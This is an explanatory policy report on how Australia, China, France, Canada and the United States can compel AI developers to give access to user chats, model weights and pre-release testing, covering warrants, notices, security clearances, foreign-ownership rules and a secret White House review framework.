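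**Logging one account's chats** would probably be allowed. Suppose police have a warrant for a user's future conversations on a service that normally deletes them. The Act treats one person's use of a service as a "target technology", so a change to that person's account is selective. If the developer can already read incoming chats, saving them does not weaken any encryption. The developer could object if the logging tool created a material risk that an intruder could reach other users' secure data. Its objection would be much stronger if the chats were end-to-end encrypted, because the ban expressly covers building "a new decryption capability".

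**Shipping altered software to everyone** is much harder to justify. An update that disabled encryption for all users, or added a secret way to log in, would clearly break the ban. The case is less clear for an update that everyone receives but activates only on the suspect's phone. The government could call this selective, but the developer could reply that the dormant code is on every phone, and that a criminal who learned to activate it could read other people's data. If that risk is real, the developer has the better argument. An agency could avoid the problem by asking the developer to send the altered update only to the suspect's phone, since the Act lists an update on a particular computer as a target technology.

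The ban covers only weaknesses in "electronic protection", such as encryption and authentication, so it usually does not cover changes to a model's answers. For example, it would probably not apply if a notice required a developer to make its chatbot ask a suspect where he was staying. The developer would have to argue instead that the demand was disproportionate or needed a warrant. Notices can require a company to modify a service and to help conceal a covert operation, but the clause on concealment excludes false statements and dishonest conduct. A developer could therefore argue that a notice cannot require it to make its model lie.

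Notices can also require "technical information", which the Act does not define and which might include source code. It is less clear whether they could cover model weights. ASIO could cite the clause on "facilitating or assisting access" to software and ask for a copy of the model to run on its own systems. The developer could reply that helping with an investigation does not mean giving up its main product, and that Australia's Constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. ASD might have more use than ASIO for a model that can find software flaws, but it can only make a request that the developer is free to refuse.

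### Why critics want clearer rules and an independent issuer

The Act does not define "class of technology", which might mean every encrypted messaging app or just one company's app. On the broader reading, an agency could argue that a flaw in one popular app does not affect the whole class. Later clauses narrow this loophole by banning actions that make "systemic methods" of encryption less effective, but the Act does not define that phrase either. The government says the ban already rules out decryption tools and anything that reduces the wider security of a company's systems. That is a reasonable summary of the clauses, but the agency seeking help usually decides first whether they apply.

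The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws, examined the Act in 2020. In *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, he concluded that most of it was necessary, but that it would be proportionate only if Parliament adopted his main recommendations. He recommended amending the definitions, including that of systemic weakness, and having an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices instead of agency heads and the Attorney-General. A retired judge would lead this work with help from technical experts, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia’s security monitor recommends changes to controversial anti-encryption legislation*. The Monitor preferred a tribunal to a court because public hearings could expose secret operations and companies' confidential information.

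The government argued that the existing conditions were enough, and that a notice only makes data accessible and readable once a warrant has authorised the agency to obtain it. The Monitor did not accept this distinction. The government's argument is fairly strong when a company only has to log one account, since someone outside the agency will normally have approved the surveillance. It is weaker when the company has to change its product, because a judge who issues a warrant for one suspect may never consider the effect on everyone else.

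Parliament has since adopted some of the Monitor's advice. He recommended giving the powers to anti-corruption bodies, and by April 2025 the Act listed them as eligible agencies. But agency heads and the Attorney-General still issued the compulsory notices, and the definition of systemic weakness still referred to a "whole class of technology".

A parliamentary committee also reviewed the law. Its report (Parliament of Australia) covers the law's effect on industry and stakeholders' concerns about the definitions, and includes comments from Labor members. In October 2025 a committee recommended passing another surveillance bill unchanged, but according to the Parliament of Australia (2025), that bill amends three other laws, not Part 15. The government has left many broader questions for a later reform of electronic surveillance. Responding to a separate review of police hacking powers, the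 Department of Home Affairs fully agreed to only 4 of the Monitor's 21 recommendations.

### How often agencies use the powers

Official figures for law-enforcement bodies show many requests and almost no compulsory notices:

| Year (July–June) | Assistance requests | Assistance notices | Capability notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

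The figures for 2022–23 come from InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases*, which counted 30 uses of the powers in 2021–22. According to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*, the two notices in 2023–24 were the first from the federal police, and only the New South Wales police had issued any before. New South Wales made 43 of the 58 requests in 2024–25. Across all agencies that year, 23 requests concerned homicide and related offences, 11 drugs and 2 terrorism.

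In November 2026, Andrew Warnes, a Home Affairs official, told Canadian senators that 99% of notices had been voluntary and that Australia had never issued a capability notice (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian ‘lawful access’ system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*). His second statement adds to the annual figures, which leave out ASIO even though it can also ask for a capability notice.

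The pattern suggests that agencies can usually get the help they want without a formal order. Companies may still help reluctantly, since they know that a compulsory notice could follow. Some may also have built something new, because a voluntary request can ask for that too. If the Attorney-General proposed a capability notice and the company then agreed to help, the published count of capability notices would still be zero. The figures also omit which companies were involved, how intrusive each request was, and all requests from the three intelligence agencies.

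The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects law-enforcement agencies' use of the powers, has found careless practice. InnovationAus' *‘Sloppy’ cops flout tech surveillance laws* reports that New South Wales police used forms with pre-ticked boxes meant to show that an officer had considered the legal tests. Federal and Queensland police made requests when they already had the access they needed, according to iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers*. Secrecy may be part of the cause, since agencies often can't tell what others have already requested. The published totals are also uncertain, because the Ombudsman counted 69 requests in 2023–24, according to Cyber Daily, nine more than the department did.

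### Could an agency secretly order one employee to act?

The law's text mostly suggests that an agency cannot order an employee to sabotage a product and forbid them to tell their employer, which some software engineers feared after the law passed. Notices go to a "designated communications provider", and the secrecy rules list a provider's employees as a separate group. Employees are also immune from lawsuits for acts connected with something the provider did to comply, which implies that the provider is involved.

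The wording still leaves some doubt about whether an employee can count as a provider. One category of provider is a "person" who "develops, supplies or updates software", and the lower fine for individuals confirms that an individual can be a provider. An aggressive official might argue that this describes an engineer at an AI company, but the more natural reading is that it covers people who work for themselves, such as independent app developers. An employee who received a notice could argue that he was free to tell his employer, because the Act allows disclosures "in connection with the administration or execution" of Part 15. No court is publicly known to have ruled on this.

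Contractors are a more realistic concern. A freelance engineer or cloud host could itself count as a provider, so an agency might serve a notice on the contractor instead of the AI developer. The contractor could then face prison for warning the developer, unless an exception applied.

Australia's Crimes Act applies more directly to individual employees. A magistrate can order a particular person, including an employee of a computer's owner, to help police access a computer covered by a search warrant. Such an order could force an engineer to unlock a server, but the power is for obtaining data, not for changing a product.

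## What can China, France and Canada demand of their AI developers?

Chinese law lets the state demand more of AI developers than French or Canadian law does, and gives the companies fewer ways to object. France can order a company to decrypt data if the company is able to, but in 2025 its parliament refused to make messaging companies build in government access. Canada is close to requiring companies to build in access, under a bill that passed its Senate on December 3, 2026.

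China is home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, France to Mistral, and Canada to Cohere. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have ordered any of the five to hand over chats or model weights.

### The dispute over China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to a summary by China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law.

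Many Western officials read this as a duty to hand over anything the agencies ask for. Tanner (2017) called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. On the officials' reading, DeepSeek could not legally refuse an agency's request for a user's chats or the company's newest model weights.

Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that Chinese law gives the state no power to make a company install backdoors. The National Intelligence Law offers some support for this argument. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's rights, and Article 19 forbids officials to exceed their powers. The law punishes obstruction with up to 15 days' detention, or more if it amounts to a crime, but does not clearly make it an offence to decline a request. The final version also has softer duties in some places than the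 May 2017 draft and is less explicit about who must fulfil them, according to CCAS's *CHINA-NATIONAL INTELLIGENCE LAW*.

The narrower reading probably fits the text better, but it is a poor guide to what a company could do in practice. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that written limits mean little if no independent court will enforce them. A company that receives an excessive request can complain to the agency's superiors, but no company is publicly known to have challenged such a request in court.

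### Data, decryption and software flaws

The dispute over Article 7 matters less than it seems for user data, because other Chinese laws are more specific. The Data Security Law of 2021 lets the police and state security agencies obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate crime. They must follow "strict approval procedures", which the law does not describe. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and its managers face smaller fines.

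The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Read literally, that definition covers model weights and source code, so the Chinese government has a clearer legal basis for demanding a model than the US government has under FISA. An agency would still have to link its demand to national security or a crime, but Chinese law defines national security very broadly.

According to China Justice Observer, China's National Security Law of 2015 also requires citizens and organisations to provide "facilities or other assistance" for security work, and the Counterespionage Law forbids them from refusing to give evidence in a spying investigation. A counterterrorism law requires telecoms and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption.

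Another rule gives the state early knowledge of security flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rule probably covers flaws in a chatbot's app. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that China's main civilian intelligence agency could get these reports. If so, the agency might exploit a flaw before the company fixes it.

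In late 2021 an Alibaba cloud engineer found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

Chinese regulators are known to have used one power directly on AI developers, the power to inspect them. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer chatbots to the public to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others, partly to see how they answered politically sensitive questions. Regulators can test a running model by asking it questions, so these tests don't show that they took copies of the models.

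China was planning further AI legislation in November 2026, but it is not publicly known whether the new laws would change any of developers' duties to give access.

### Party committees, state shares and travel limits

The Chinese state also has informal ways to influence a company. Communist Party rules require a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support its activities. Alibaba has a party committee, but this is weak evidence that anyone uses the committee to collect data, because a great many private Chinese companies of all kinds have one.

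State shareholdings are more varied. In January 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator was reported to have taken a 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary that does not develop the company's models. Such "golden shares" can come with a board seat and influence over content. In March 2025 Zhipu, another AI developer, raised more than a billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou city funds. A large shareholder can ask for information and influence appointments, but there is no public evidence that these investors obtained chats or weights.

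Travel limits put pressure on individuals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These reports suggest that officials and the company wanted to keep know-how in China. They don't show that intelligence agencies had obtained it. But an engineer who cannot leave the country would find it hard to refuse a request from those agencies.

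The most direct accusation came in June 2025, when an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network and willingly helping China's military. The official published no evidence. DeepSeek has said in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, which makes the data subject to Chinese law but does not show what the state has collected.

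### France: decryption without a backdoor

France's rules on intelligence surveillance are in the Code of Internal Security and largely date from 2015. *From Deep State Illegality to Law of the Land* (Tréguer, 2016) traces how France gave legal backing to surveillance its agencies had already carried out. The prime minister authorises each measure after an independent commission gives its opinion. If he overrides a negative opinion, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, has 24 hours to rule.

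Article L871-1 of the code requires companies that provide encryption services to give authorised agents, within 72 hours, the means of decrypting data. Agents can also ask the company to decrypt the data, unless it shows that it can't. Refusal can lead to two years in prison. Mistral might count as such a company if it encrypts the chats it stores and holds the keys. But the article seems aimed at secure communications, and no court is publicly known to have applied it to an AI developer.

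In early 2025 the French Senate tried to go further by adding a clause to a drug-trafficking bill. It would have required encrypted messaging services to give intelligence agencies readable messages, with fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. Interior Minister Bruno Retailleau argued that an agency could join a conversation as an invisible participant without weakening the encryption. Opponents replied that a criminal or foreign spy could learn to do the same. The National Assembly rejected the clause that March by 119 votes to 24.

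The Senate itself had voted days earlier for the opposite rule, a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would forbid the state to make encryption companies weaken their products. An Assembly committee kept the clause in September 2025.

These provisions are of little use for obtaining a model, but France's Defence Code is more promising. Since 2023 it has let the cabinet requisition any company's goods and services, for compensation, to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the population or to essential national activities. Ministers could argue that they need a model's weights, or the computers that run it, and that these count as goods. Mistral could reply that the state only needs to use the model, not own a copy. The government is not publicly known to have tried to use this power on any AI developer.

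### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canadian police and CSIS, the country's intelligence service, can already get a warrant or court order for a user's data. But companies don't have to have systems that can produce that data, according to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026). The exception is a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephony.

The government first tried to change this in Bill C-2, a border-security bill of June 2025 (Fasken, 2025). In March 2026 it put the surveillance powers into a separate bill, C-22, which kept the core of the earlier framework, according to the Canadian law firm Fasken (2026). The House of Commons passed C-22 on June 18. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reported on December 4 that the Senate had passed it with amendments by 58 votes to 6, so it had to return to the Commons and was not yet law.

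The bill covers anyone who provides an "electronic service" to people in Canada or does business there. The term includes any service that creates, stores or processes information electronically, so a chatbot easily qualifies. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged the bill could reach AI services, and that its language was broader than that used in any comparable country they had examined. Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree called the definition "deliberately broad" and said the government had no immediate plans to expand beyond telecoms, satellite and social media companies, but wanted to be able to.

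The cabinet can impose duties on classes of "core providers" by regulation, and the minister can impose the same duties on any other provider by order. These duties include building and maintaining ways to extract data, installing equipment, and keeping metadata, such as records of when an account connected, for up to six months. Companies would not have to keep content or web browsing histories.

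The metadata rule could matter a lot for an AI developer that keeps few logs, because senators rejected an amendment that would have limited the duty to metadata companies already collect. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) quotes a senior police officer who told senators that it "becomes problematic" when a company claims collection doesn't fit its business. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, some of which run its models on their own systems. In those cases, an order to Cohere might produce little, but the minister could instead send one to the business or its cloud host.

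**Encryption.** Under an amendment in the House of Commons' *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), a company would not have to decrypt data unless it supplied the encryption and holds what it needs to decrypt it. The company also would not have to comply with any requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability". The definition of that term excludes risks that relate only to people covered by a warrant, much as Australia's ban allows a weakness aimed at one target.

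Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to forbid orders to decrypt data or circumvent any electronic protection, but the Senate defeated it by 49 votes to 13. One opponent said the amendment would undermine police access and was also unnecessary, because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. A chatbot developer that copied a user's prompt before encrypting it would not be decrypting anything, so the limit on decryption might not apply. The developer would then have to argue that the copying tool was a systemic vulnerability.

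**Approval, secrecy and challenge.** The minister must hear the company before making an order, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve it. An order can last up to two years, and the agency that reviews Canada's intelligence services receives a copy. The company may not reveal what an order contains or that it received one, except as the order itself or later written permission from the minister allows. A company can ask the Federal Court to review an order if it first gives the minister 15 days' notice. Under the bill's original text, published in MyParliament's *Bill C-22* (2026), a company can be fined up to C$500,000 for each day it disobeys an order.

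The Senate also added a requirement that every obligation be necessary and proportionate. The government opposes this, and Geist argues that ministers should explain which unnecessary or disproportionate obligations they want to impose. His challenge is fair because Britain and Australia already apply such a test to their notices.

If the bill becomes law, its new police powers take effect after 180 days. They include court orders, available on reasonable suspicion, for subscriber information from anyone who serves the public. The duties to build access start later, on a date the cabinet chooses. *Years of Uncertainty* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials told a senator the first regulations would probably take 18 months to two years and the rest perhaps five years. But a ministerial order does not depend on those regulations, so an AI developer could receive one before the government had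 named any core providers.

The bill would do little to help an agency obtain model weights, because the capabilities it requires are for obtaining data under a warrant or similar authority. Inspectors could enter business premises and copy "any document or electronic data", but only to check compliance. Taking a model for the government's own use would be well outside that purpose.

In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVH to hand over data on servers in France, Britain and Australia, partly because the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The ruling is under appeal, according to *Bill C-22* (Song and Graham, 2026). If it stands, Canadian police could use the same argument against Mistral.

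### The three systems compared

| | China | France | Canada (Bill C-22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Any organisation; data of any kind | Encryption providers, for decryption | Any electronic service offered or run in Canada |
| **Approval** | Internal procedures, not published in the law | Prime minister, after a commission's opinion | Minister, then Intelligence Commissioner |
| **Duty to build** | Technical interfaces, in terrorism cases | No general duty for AI developers | Yes, unless it creates a systemic vulnerability |
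| **Secrecy** | Duty to protect intelligence secrets | Criminal penalties for revealing surveillance | Ban on disclosure unless the minister permits it |
| **Challenge** | Complaint to higher officials | Commission, then Council of State | Federal Court |

### What changes when the weights are public

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral have published the weights of many of their models. Any government, including the developer's own, can download these weights without an order or approval, and the developer will not know.

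Publishing a model's weights does not protect the privacy of people who use the developer's own service. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app still sends their chats to DeepSeek. If they run the same model on their own computer, DeepSeek receives nothing. If they use it through an American cloud company, that company handles the chats and is subject to US law. The choice of host can therefore matter more for a user's privacy than the developer's nationality.

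A developer that publishes a model still has its unreleased models, earlier versions without safety training, and usually its training data and much of its code. A state that wants any of this must still get it from the developer, by order or otherwise. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed, and for those it is in much the same position as OpenAI.

Public weights make it easier to detect interference in a developer's hosted service, because researchers can run the published model and compare its answers with the service's. Users of a closed chatbot cannot make this comparison. However, a difference might only reflect an ordinary filter or a newer version. The comparison would also miss a hidden trigger that the developer had trained into the model before publishing it, because both copies would contain it.

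## How do contracts, clearances and ownership rules bring the state inside an AI company?

A company that wants classified work from the US government has to let officials inspect its premises, investigate its executives and restrict its foreign investors. No law requires an AI developer to seek such work, so it accepts these conditions by agreement. US agencies' pre-release tests of new models are also formally voluntary, but by late 2026 developers had good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

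### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's approval for a company to hold classified information. The rules make no special provision for AI developers. They appear in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and the process in eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* has five main parts:

1. **Sponsorship.** A company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires secrets.
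2. **Review of the company.** It must be organised under US law, located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles this for the military and many other agencies.
3. **Cleared executives.** The senior manager, the security officer and the official who runs the programme against insider threats all need personal clearances. One person can hold more than one of these posts.
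4. **Other owners and directors.** Anyone else with power over the company's decisions must either get a clearance or formally give up access to secrets.
5. **Other staff.** The company puts forward employees who need secrets for their jobs. The government investigates each of them and decides, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

A developer needs a clearance only if its own people need access to classified information. Without one, it could deliver a model to an agency and never learn how the agency used it. But an engineer who had to investigate why the model failed on a classified task would need a personal clearance, and her employer would normally need a facility clearance. Companies may not use a clearance in their advertising, so outsiders can infer little when a developer doesn't mention one. Job advertisements are a better clue, because companies may advertise positions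 that require a clearance.

### Inspections and reports

DCSA inspects cleared companies regularly. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, it usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and it can examine employees and every area the company controls. Inspectors are there to check that classified information is safe, so they would have no proper basis for copying an unclassified model. When officials investigate an employee, the company must also arrange private interviews and provide personnel and security records.

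The company has to report a good deal without being asked, according to the eCFR:

- signs of possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at any of its sites, which go to the FBI
- damaging information about cleared employees, and suspicious approaches to them
- any employee who no longer wants access to secrets, and the reason
- changes of ownership, and talks that could lead to foreign control

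The third of these could be awkward at an AI company, because some AI researchers object to military work. If an engineer left a weapons project on principle, her employer would have to tell the government why.

After certain cyberattacks, Pentagon staff can also ask for access to equipment they need for forensic analysis. If hackers had reached the servers holding a developer's weights, investigators might want to examine those servers.

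DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect secrets. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. This material would presumably include a model the company had fine-tuned on classified data.

### Who inside the company may know

Clearances can prevent a company's own directors from finding out what some of its staff are doing. To exclude a director from classified information, the board must pass a resolution stating that he will not have access to it and that he holds no position that would let him "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. A director who joined an AI company's board to oversee safety could therefore have little say over some of its riskiest work.

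The same problem can arise lower down in the company. A cleared engineer might see an agency use a model in a way that breaks the developer's usage policy. If that use was classified, she could not describe it to an uncleared colleague who enforces the policy. She could tell the senior manager, who has to stay fully informed about the facility's classified work. But a large developer might do this work through a subsidiary with its own senior manager. DCSA assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately, and if it lets the parent stay outside the classified work, the people who run the parent may know very little about it.

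### Foreign investors

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has power over it that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* counts this power even if the foreign interest has never used it. Officials consider any record of espionage or illegal technology transfer, the sensitivity of the secrets, and whether a foreign government owns a stake. A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it puts a remedy in place.

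The remedies become stricter as the investor's power grows. The percentages in the table are examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, not fixed thresholds.

| Remedy | When officials may use it | What the investor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The stake is too small for a board seat (e.g. 10%) | Its shares, but no secrets or influence over classified work |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a board seat but not control (e.g. 25%) | A voice in the business, alongside at least one cleared American outside director |
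| Special security agreement | The investor effectively controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor effectively controls the company | A veto over major steps such as a merger, while three cleared Americans cast its votes |

For example, a Gulf state's investment fund might own 25% of a Californian AI lab and appoint one director. If the US Energy Department wanted the lab to help with nuclear weapons research, it would sponsor the lab for a clearance. The department handles such clearances itself rather than through DCSA.

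The lab declares the fund's stake on a standard form. Officials conclude that the lab is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and they are especially careful because the investor is a foreign government. The lab and the officials agree on a security control agreement. The lab adds a cleared American with no previous ties to the lab or the fund to its board, and sets up a committee of cleared directors to oversee classified and export-controlled work. The fund's director still helps decide on budgets and products, but cannot see the nuclear project. Officials meet the committee at least once a year.

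Later the fund offers to raise its stake to 60%. The lab must report the talks to the Energy Department, even before there is a deal. If the fund wants to stay represented on the board, it can ask for a special security agreement, but the Energy Department would then have to find that giving the lab nuclear secrets is consistent with national security. A proxy agreement avoids that step, but the fund would have to leave nearly every decision to three Americans whom the US government had approved, even though it owned most of the lab. If the fund wants to influence how the lab develops its models, it might do better to stay at 25%.

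FOCI remedies give the government a say in who sits on the board and let it see much of the company's dealings with its investors, but they do not entitle officials to chats or weights.

A rule that the Pentagon proposed on May 7, 2026 would extend these reviews to many contractors that do not handle classified information. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that these contractors would have to disclose their owners and, where necessary, accept FOCI remedies. The proposal covers most awards above $5 million. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reports that DCSA expects its yearly caseload to rise from about 2,000 to 41,000. A developer might then have to disclose its foreign investors to sell the Pentagon a chatbot for office work, unless an exemption applied.

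### Foreign-investment agreements

A developer can face similar conditions even if it wants no government business. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and of some smaller stakes in them. It can approve a deal on condition that the parties sign a binding security agreement.

Such agreements can reach further into a company than a FOCI remedy does. A draft agreement with TikTok, which Forbes reported on in 2023 but which never took effect, would have let officials inspect the app's American servers with little or no notice and veto some executive appointments. In 2025 the government approved a Japanese company's purchase of U.S. Steel after receiving a "golden share" that let it veto several business decisions. The share is somewhat like those that Chinese state funds hold in technology companies.

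Officials could ask an AI developer for the right to inspect its data centres or to veto changes in who can access its model weights. The committee keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has accepted such terms.

### Models on classified networks

A developer's control over a model it sells to the military depends mostly on where the model runs. The developer can normally monitor use, change safeguards and cut off access if the model runs on its own servers, but on an agency's classified network it can do so only if the agency gives it access. Some classified work runs in a cloud company's secure data centres, where the developer's control depends on the contract and on what the host allows.

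The court record in Anthropic's lawsuit showed that the company cannot see or control the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, though the Pentagon still depends on the company for newer versions.

OpenAI's model at Los Alamos also runs on the customer's computer, from weights that OpenAI delivered. Less is clear about its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three contractual restrictions:

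- no mass surveillance inside the United States
- no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons
- no use for high-stakes automated decisions

In that statement, OpenAI did not explain where the models run, who holds the weights or how it would learn of a breach. If the Pentagon runs its own copy, OpenAI may be no more able than Anthropic to see whether the Pentagon keeps to the limits.

By early May 2026, seven companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology on classified systems: Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and the AI start-up Reflection. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) names the companies but does not give the terms of the agreements. It adds that Claude had previously been the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed in classified settings. The new agreements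 weaken each developer's bargaining position, since the Pentagon can now turn to a competitor if one developer insists on a restriction.

Google's position is more complicated because DeepMind is based in London. Only a company organised and located in the United States can hold a US facility clearance, so Google would have to handle American secrets through its American business.

### The memorandum of June 5

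President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the government's general terms for such contracts. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

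This does not require a developer to hand over weights. An agency could accept a contract in which the developer promises not to change or withdraw a model it hosts. But a copy on the agency's own computers would protect it better than a promise, so the memorandum gives agencies a reason to prefer the copy. The memorandum also allows agencies to customise commercial AI themselves when the ordinary product does not suit a mission. An agency with the weights and enough skill could use that permission to weaken a model's safeguards, though its contract with the developer might forbid this.

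The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could lose sales even if its model was one component of another company's product. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

The government has a sensible reason for the rule on modification. Soldiers who rely on a tool need to know that its maker won't switch it off during an operation. That reason is less convincing as an argument against limits on use, because a ban on mass surveillance doesn't let the maker switch the tool off. Agencies evidently don't treat every such limit as a violation, since OpenAI described its three restrictions as part of its agreement a month after the memorandum came out.

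EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but that doesn't address Anthropic's concern about new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for.

The memorandum also directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their best models from theft, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." A developer that accepted this help might let the government look into employees who had never applied for a clearance.

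### Do testers get the weights?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements cover tests both before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, so a developer that deals with Commerce may also be showing them its model.

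President Trump's executive order of June 2 added a voluntary preview of up to 30 days for models with advanced hacking abilities. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft on May 21 because he feared it would slow American AI.

Neither the order nor the Commerce Department's announcement mentions weights. Under the order, published in the Federal Register, developers give the government "access", subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. That wording is consistent with the developer running a version of its model with reduced safeguards on its own servers while testers send it prompts.

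Classified tests are harder to run that way. If evaluators are testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, and their questions contain real secrets, they cannot send those questions to an ordinary commercial server. The model has to run on a system approved for secrets, so a copy of its weights has to be there too. The government, a cloud company or the developer itself could own that system. The Commerce Department's agreements allow testing in classified environments, so government testers may sometimes hold a copy, but this isn't clear from the announcement.

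### The unpublished framework

Under the June order, officials had 60 days to design the detailed rules for the preview. They finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 several large technology companies went to Washington to review the framework. The White House had no plans to show it to anyone else, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that day.

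Smaller developers have to guess at rules that their biggest competitors helped to shape. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents on September 1. It argued that the government was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its list of them, which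 reveals a little about how the system works:

- The framework itself is only seven pages long and carries the date July 31.
- Another 28 records are messages that tell AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The earliest dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework.
- The government withheld those messages partly because it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes.
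- For the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May.

The second item suggests that officials were approving early customers before they had finished the rules for doing so, which fits what Constantin reported in July. The third item shows that the voluntary system has given the White House information about who AI companies' customers are, which the government might otherwise have needed a subpoena to get.

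### How voluntary is it?

The government's case for early testing is strong. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found flaws in every operating system and browser it tested (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). If a model can do that, banks and hospitals need time to repair their software before criminals get the same tool. The government also has classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a developer's own testers lack. It has a reason for its choice of early users too, since the companies that run power grids and payment systems have the most to fix.

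Critics mostly accept the need for testing but object to how the government gets companies to take part. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the system "de facto involuntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion and notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full release.

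The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it worries mainly about abuse. A president could delay a disfavoured company's model while approving a rival's, or count his own party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the opposition's. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the rules and the partner lists are both secret.

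Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the administration could not lawfully make the reviews mandatory without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it. They are probably right about a formal licensing rule, but a developer has very little to challenge in court when the government only requests a review. OpenAI waited about two weeks for its full release, and a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer and put its government contracts at risk.

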